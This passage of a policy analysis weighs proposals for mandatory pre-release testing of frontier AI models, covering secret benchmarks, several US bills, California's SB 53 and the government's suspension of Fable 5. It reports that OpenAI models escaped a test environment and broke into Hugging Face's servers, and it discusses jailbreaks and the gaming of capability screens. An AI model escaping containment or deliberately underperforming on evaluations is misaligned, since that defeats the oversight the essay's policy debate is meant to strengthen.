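Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives the most accurate picture of what customers will get, but it leaves little time to add safeguards and does nothing about dangers during development. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes requiring developers to disclose any system that reaches the level set by the classified benchmark, whatever the system's stage of development. That would give earlier warning, though developers would have to run the tests many times during training.

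### Must one test a model to learn whether it must be tested?

A capability trigger seems circular. Nobody knows whether a new model can complete 16 steps until somebody tests it on the practice network, and by then much of the evaluation that the trigger was supposed to start is already done.

It also matters who runs this first test. If the developer does, a low score spares it weeks of outside review. It can get one without falsifying anything, by giving the model poor tools or little computing time, or by stopping as soon as the results look harmless. If the government runs the test, it needs access to the model first, but the trigger was meant to decide whether it gets that access. Executive Order 14409 lets developers come forward voluntarily, so it avoids the problem only for those that do.

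The usual reply is to test in two stages. A screen that takes little work covers many models, and only those it flags get a full evaluation. The screen could be the mostly automatic comparison with an older, safe model, and the full evaluation would add thorough elicitation and comparisons with human experts.

The saving can be large. Suppose a testing office expects 40 new models a year, and that a screen takes one team two days and a full evaluation takes it 15. Evaluating every model fully would take 40 × 15 = 600 team-days. If the screen flags eight models, the total is

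(40 × 2) + (8 × 15) = 200 team-days.

The two-stage method remains cheaper unless the screen flags at least 35 of the 40 models. The office can therefore set the screen's pass mark well below the capability threshold, even though this will send a fair number of harmless models to the second stage. It should do so because a dangerous model that passes the screen gets no further examination.

This addresses the complaint about cost. But the circularity remains at the screening stage, because officials still need a rule for choosing which models to screen. That rule must rest on something they can establish without testing the model, such as its training compute, the developer's spending or a leading company's imminent release of a new model. Koessler and colleagues accept this and would use compute as the initial filter, with capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards.

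For established developers, a law could also use the previous model as a starting point. If a company's last model completed 14 steps and scores have been rising by about four steps per generation, the law could presume that the next model will reach 16 and require outside access unless the company shows otherwise. This presumption needs no new test, but it doesn't help with a newcomer's first model or a sudden jump from a low score.

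Supporters of capability triggers therefore need some version of the compute or company rules they criticise. They differ from supporters of those rules mainly in wanting to require little testing until someone has seen a worrying result.

### A threshold that nobody outside can see

Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to plan, because they can't tell whether a model will fall above the threshold. A company that plans to launch a model in six weeks may find that the model is covered and that it must keep it even from trusted partners for up to 30 days. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask early, but this will probably be easier for a laboratory that already deals with the right officials than for a start-up. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed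 the framework. A coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published.

People outside the industry can't check the system. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face break-in, or whether their own work duplicates the official tests. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders currently would have no reliable way to detect them.

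Honest mistakes would be hard to detect too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no independent expert can catch an error.

There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. A realistic hacking benchmark may also contain working attack methods or reveal which weaknesses the government fears most, so publishing it could help attackers.

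This argument for secrecy applies to the tasks, but it is weaker for the pass mark. Publishing the pass mark would help honest developers plan. It would also help a dishonest developer aim just below it, although that is difficult without seeing the tasks. The argument hardly applies to the terms of participation, the choice of trusted partners or the procedure for challenging a result, all of which can be published while the tasks stay secret.

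The Federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified but bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but this seems worthwhile to have someone who can say that the benchmark is wrong.

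Protect Democracy has tried to get the unclassified part released. On 7 August it sent four agencies its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), seeking records including the framework's complete text, and on 1 September it sued to speed up the response. It also wants to know who takes part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It has not asked for the classified benchmark or threshold, so the government could release everything it wants without revealing any test questions to developers or attackers.

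The first response was 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The records revealed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration may also be restricting other information about the tests. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

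In an article that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court, Michelle De Mooy warned that a temporary process built on White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI, without input from researchers or the public.

### Setting capability thresholds by public regulation

Congress could require officials to set the thresholds in public regulations. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in June, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The secretary would have to consult developers, academics and security experts, and give particular weight to abilities and behaviour in areas including cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and attempts by a model to evade human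 control.

A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to report certain events and discoveries to the secretary within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. It would have to report that its model had capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or weapons, even if nobody had misused them. The bill would not require the developer to let anyone test the model before release. If Congress added a requirement for a full evaluation, a report of dangerous capabilities could trigger it.

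The bill also limits how governments may use the reports against the developer that files them, which should make companies more willing to report frankly. But the seven days begin only when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that it has something to report. Without a separate duty to run at least a basic screen, a company could comply while making little effort to look for problems.

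## The case for testing every frontier model before release

A developer with no duty to look for dangerous abilities can easily avoid finding them. Supporters of universal testing would remove that option by requiring an evaluation of every new frontier model before release, regardless of its training compute or the results of the developer's own tests. The trigger would be the planned release, which the company always knows about in advance.

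The main argument for testing every frontier model before release is that no other signal is reliable enough for deciding which models to skip. Training compute and quick screens can each miss a dangerous model. Officials could combine several signals, but a dangerous model that none of them flagged would reach the public without further examination.

Skipping some models would still make sense if testing all of them cost too much. But few companies make frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five such laboratories. Suppose each releases four models a year and a full evaluation takes one team 15 working days. Testing all of them takes

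5 × 4 × 15 = 300 team-days a year,

which is less than two teams' work. A two-day screen that cleared half the models would bring the total down to (20 × 2) + (10 × 15) = 190 team-days. The screen therefore saves about half a team, which is a small gain to set against the chance of letting a dangerous model through. The saving would be much larger if the law covered many more companies, or if every minor update counted as a new model.

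### How governments check other dangerous products

Supporters also point to other products that governments check before use. In the US, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed trials of its safety and effectiveness. A nuclear reactor needs a licence before it can operate, and a new airliner design needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Regulators check these products even without a sign that a particular one is dangerous, because they consider the whole class risky enough to check.

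Cars fit the argument less well. In the EU, an authority must approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government can test them later and order a recall. So the comparison with other industries doesn't settle whether an AI developer should need permission to release a model or should only face consequences afterwards.

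The comparison has other limits. Regulators and drug companies broadly agree on how to run a trial, whereas AI testers have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and must also guess what attackers will try. A medicine's formula can stay the same for decades, but Anthropic replaced its June 2026 models with successors in September. A reactor needs a licence even if it never sells electricity, whereas a testing duty that begins at release does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. Such a duty would not have prevented the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July.

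### What counts as a new frontier model

Testing every frontier model still requires a definition of "frontier", so someone must still choose a threshold. OpenAI's proposal refers to the most capable models and leaves the threshold to be set later. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act use training compute and company size, so they can still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Universal testing removes the second filter, which lets a developer already covered by the rule avoid a full evaluation because of a low score.

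A law also has to define when a changed model counts as new. Developers adjust their models constantly, and fully evaluating every change would overwhelm the testers. Anthropic proposes requiring a new public report when a model going on general release is materially more capable than its developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is useful because a developer can make a model more dangerous without further training by removing a filter.

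The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the US House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its parameters, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is nearly circular, because the developer needs it to know whether an assessment is necessary. The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write clearer criteria.

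### OpenAI's blueprint: a test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

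Khan objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Measurement is a harder problem. Khan writes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI), or even cyber and weapons capabilities. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it will evaluate. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, keep the final say over their content, and have others validate them.

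Her most serious objection is that the deadline can pass before CAISI finishes its evaluations. Suppose CAISI has two teams, an evaluation takes a team 15 working days and the law allows 20. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams will have finished two evaluations and be five days into two more when the deadline passes. The other three models can then go on sale without a completed evaluation. The requirement is therefore weakest when CAISI has the most models to evaluate, which may well be when several companies are racing to release similar ones.

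OpenAI's defenders have a good answer about definitions. Congress could copy a definition from existing law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Their answer about measurement is weaker. They can say the duty starts only once CAISI is ready, and that CAISI will learn by testing, but the blueprint sets no date for CAISI to be ready and would override state laws on the same risks. Khan fears that Congress would cancel the state laws quickly and then wait years for a working federal replacement.

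Defenders can argue that without a deadline, an understaffed office could hold up a model indefinitely. This justifies having a deadline, but it doesn't justify automatic release when the office misses it. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In the example above, 25 more working days would let the two teams finish all five evaluations.

The remaining dispute is about the lack of a veto. Khan grants that it is reasonable not to want a single government censor between a company and the public, and she thinks disclosure and liability would work for most of the framework. They work badly for the worst cases, because a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. A defender could reply that CAISI's warning would reach a government with other powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But public safety would then depend on officials stretching laws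 written for other purposes, which a new law is supposed to avoid.

### Anthropic's framework: grounds for stopping a model

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Under it, a developer would test its own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would publish the results when it released a significantly more capable model, and report publicly on its overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, the developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, and would publish a review saying where it disagreed with the developer.

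A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several possible limits on these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, or act only on the listed grounds rather than its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, which is some protection against a president who wants to favour one company.

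The framework is closer to the American system for cars than to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, to which Khan likens it, because no one has to certify a model before release. The only testing it guarantees before release is the developer's own. Suppose a developer publishes its six-monthly report in January and releases a much more capable model in March. It must publish its own test results in March, but the outside evaluator only has to review the latest six-monthly report. The next report isn't due until July, so the first outside review of the new model could appear four months after the public got it. Congress could fix this by requiring the evaluator to finish reviewing a model before its release.

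In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

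The draft's test for blocking a model seems narrower than the one in the June framework, although an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. The framework refers to a "significant" risk, while the draft requires an "imminent" one. A model that could help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next two years might pose a significant risk but not an imminent one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

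### Release only with approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go further. His MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would ban the release of an advanced model without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet* and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would evaluate models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

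Requiring approval matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model completes 15 steps of the practice network from the opening section, and the testers can't agree whether better tools would get it to 20. A developer that needs approval must wait until someone settles the question, but it could go ahead if the government had to prove a danger before blocking the release. Supporters prefer requiring approval because a delay lasts a few weeks, whereas the parameters of a released model may be impossible to recall. However, the requirement also gives officials considerable power over companies, and a slow office can delay harmless models too.

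An earlier Senate bill came close to this approach. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department the information it asked for before deploying them. Those who deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill did not require a model to pass the tests.

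Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for less at the time. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that he had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, without endorsing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. By June 2026, Anthropic had proposed ways for the government to block a model.

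### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring every model to pass an outside test first. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and the Democrat Lori Trahan co-led it. In the July text, a frontier developer assesses a new model's risks itself and must publish a report on them before or when it deploys the model.

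Only developers in the bill's "very large" tier must also hire a licensed verification organisation. It would have access to the company's records and systems, cover internal use as well as releases, and report at least every six months. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

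A verification organisation that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. Violating an order can cost the developer $10 million a day.

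Much would depend on how courts read "imminent". The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A court might decide that any model able to cause a catastrophe today presents such a risk, or it might ask for evidence that someone is about to use the model to cause one. A capability evaluation could satisfy the first reading but probably not the second. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, so a narrow reading would leave the government with fewer options than it has now.

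*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the July bill would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. For example, developers would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which count even if no harm has happened. Very large developers might not have to get outside assessments until about 18 months after the bill became law, even with no delay in licensing. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and these developers could then wait up to a year after it licensed the first organisation with room for a client.

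Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, targeting laws such as California's SB 53. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It keeps the verification organisations and a power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

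The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover the period when a developer already relies on a powerful model that nobody outside the company has seen. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

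The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require human oversight of their development, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest training runs will by then use eight times as much compute.

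| Proposal | When an outsider must examine the model | Who examines it | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before public release, once CAISI has the capacity | CAISI | The developer publishes the findings and its response, but may release the model |
| Anthropic's framework | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment | Independent evaluator | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models in use |
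| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organisation | No approval, so no release |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Before deployment | Energy Department programme | No automatic ban; the developer must take part but need not pass |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | At least every six months, for very large developers | Licensed verification organisation | Emergency order lasting 45 or 90 days |
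| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block the model |

### What the proposers stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to obey the rules they propose, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Both could also benefit, because a single federal law is easier to follow than several state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic's June framework would allow this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions the federal law took over. Anthropic's October draft would also override some state AI laws.

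Rules can also protect established companies from new ones. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it was about to join the frontier. A large company can pay for an evaluation more easily, and its staff will already know the testers. Anthropic exempts developers below its revenue and spending limits, which helps small firms, but they still face the cost when they cross those limits.

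Anthropic has a further reason to want a binding rule, because it would lose less by holding back a model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, if the same law bound its competitors. It also has reason to want the government's power kept narrow, since the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market in June, after Anthropic had published the framework. That may help explain why the October draft is more restrictive about when officials can act, although Hashim attributes the draft's weakness to business interests in general.

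The critics and legislators also have interests. Hashim writes for the newsletter Transformer and openly favours stronger regulation. Schiff represents the state where many of the companies and their employees are based, and says he has consulted them for years. Khan's institute would not have to submit models for testing, but she suggests that government staff do the assessing, which would take work away from the private evaluators that both companies want to see grow.

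## The case against mandatory testing before release

Opponents of mandatory testing often agree with its supporters about the dangers of AI. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, told 80,000 Hours that even he, "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", has concerns about the future. According to his interviewer, Wiblin, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and calls AI-assisted bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously". But Ball fears that regulation will lock society into a suboptimal arrangement, and he thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding once the public wants something done.

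Ball wants some government action on AI. In his April essay, *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he takes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview seriously, partly because the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about it. In June he joined OpenAI to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*), so he now works for a company that any testing law would cover.

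Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more generally that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses (summarised in R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*).

### What could go wrong with a testing duty

A law that requires testing before release needs tests that people can trust. Even Khan, who wants stronger rules than OpenAI proposed, says that several of the main dangers have no agreed test. A false alarm could keep a useful model off the market, and a mistaken finding that a model is safe would carry the government's authority.

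Good tests also go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but a model that finds it now gives them none, because ordinary scanners find it too. A legal test that included Log4Shell would have needed rewriting as soon as the flaw became known.

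Delay can hurt defenders as well as attackers. Suppose attackers will have an equally capable model in 20 weeks whatever the first developer does, and hospitals need 16 weeks with the model to find and repair flaws in their software. If the developer releases it at once, the hospitals finish four weeks before the attackers have their model. If a six-week review delays the release, the hospitals finish two weeks after the attackers have it. Supporters of testing reasonably reply that developers can give defenders the model during the review. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, sharing it with about 150 organisations, according to Breaking Defense. This helps the organisations on the list much more than the small software suppliers left off it.

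Other objections concern power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that safety rules can concentrate power in a few hands, while open development lets more people find and counter threats. He would regulate how AI is used instead. Christopher Koopman's objection to the NSA's secret benchmark would be stronger if Congress made the federal programme mandatory, because a company could then lose the right to sell a model over a test it had never seen.

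Regulators can also become too cautious. The Spectator Australia cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, quoting the Trump administration's complaint that the commission tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and held back nuclear power. But the same article says the US regulated the early internet too lightly, so its historical examples don't clearly favour either side.

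### Disclosure instead of permission

The main alternative is to let companies release models but require them to explain what they are doing, report what goes wrong and pay for harm they cause. California chose this approach after rejecting a stricter one. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a way to shut models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the bill would "threaten growth, slow the pace of innovation", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves out the audits and the shutdown mechanism.

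Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering its governance, cybersecurity and use of recognised standards. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how outsiders were involved, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They may put all this in the system card they already publish.

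The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, the developer must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. It also notes that the office publishes nothing about individual incidents but gives the governor and legislature an anonymised yearly report.

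Enforcement depends heavily on employees. The law forbids retaliation against staff who report a specific and substantial catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protection. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments removed contractors from the protection, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the new maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

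New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which provides some of the checking that SB 53 lacks. California has since passed two audit laws, but neither requires developers to undergo one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 lets the state approve auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and courts can treat an audit as relevant evidence in a later lawsuit over harm. AB 1405 will require auditors to register from 2029.

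### What a year of SB 53 has shown

The New York and Illinois laws are too new to judge, so most of the evidence comes from California. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment, governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 was meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for better rules. Companies manage their own risks and disclose how, and public bodies check their disclosures.

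Checks on compliance have been weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether "anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

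She was speaking at a hearing on the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers only certain incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and these models were taking a cybersecurity test. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators to whom it gave access. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI did report the break-in to European regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

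This is a poor result for a law meant to tell the government about serious incidents. But the models broke out during testing, so it isn't a direct argument for testing before release. A better definition of a reportable incident would have covered the breakout. Ziosi and her co-authors want the government to get more information about serious incidents and California to build up its capacity for evaluation. They call SB 53 a first step that should not be the last. Two people who worked on the report, including Ball, an adviser to the project, have since joined companies the law covers.

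California may soon go further. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Opponents of mandatory testing also fear how officials would use the power to hold back models, and the Commerce Department gave them an example in June.

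Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone.

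The letter did not detail the government's concern. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic learned that officials had heard of a jailbreak, which it later traced to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

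Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official gave Axios a different reason. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. That reason depends on the model's capabilities, and would apply even if the jailbreak was trivial.

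The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of confidential letter that tells a single company it now needs a licence for certain exports. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology, and Fable's users see its answers but not its parameters. Commerce could argue that foreigners can train a copy on those answers, but its rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

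The government also has a case, which the export lawyer Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic had worked with government agencies and Amazon on a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the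 government on pre-release testing. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Two readings of the suspension

Opponents of mandatory testing can say that this is how officials behave when they have the power to stop a model. Officials acted on one company's report about another company's product, without publishing a standard that the product had failed. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Transformer, which favours government oversight, could not tell whether concern for safety or dislike of the company motivated the order. A testing law might give officials the same power permanently, with a stronger legal basis.

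*Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, draws the opposite conclusion. Sexton argues that a government veto over releases "is already the status quo", so the choice is between a veto with rules and one without. He points out that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received no such order. He wants Congress to require an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before release. He also wants the reasoning to be as public as practicable, trusted defenders to get early access, and decisions to block a model to expire and be reversible.

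Sexton concedes to his opponents that agencies can be very slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June after years of use in Europe and Asia. He also concedes that giving the executive branch authority over releases would invite more interference like the Fable 5 order. He thinks licensed private auditors might be harder for a president to influence, but the companies they audit would pay them.

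The episode supports Sexton on one important point. Fable 5 had already undergone extensive testing, some of it with the government, but this did not protect it because the officials who acted had taken no part in the evaluations and were not required to consider the results. A statute could require them to, and could forbid blocking one model for something its competitors also do.

Fixed criteria in such a statute would have helped in June, but they would have required a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and the industry had none. Mitchell describes a scale that Anthropic has since drafted. It adds scores for how much new ability a jailbreak gives attackers, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score about zero for new ability. But Anthropic wrote the scale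 just after the dispute, so others would have to test and amend it before a law could rely on it.

### Harm that a lawsuit cannot undo

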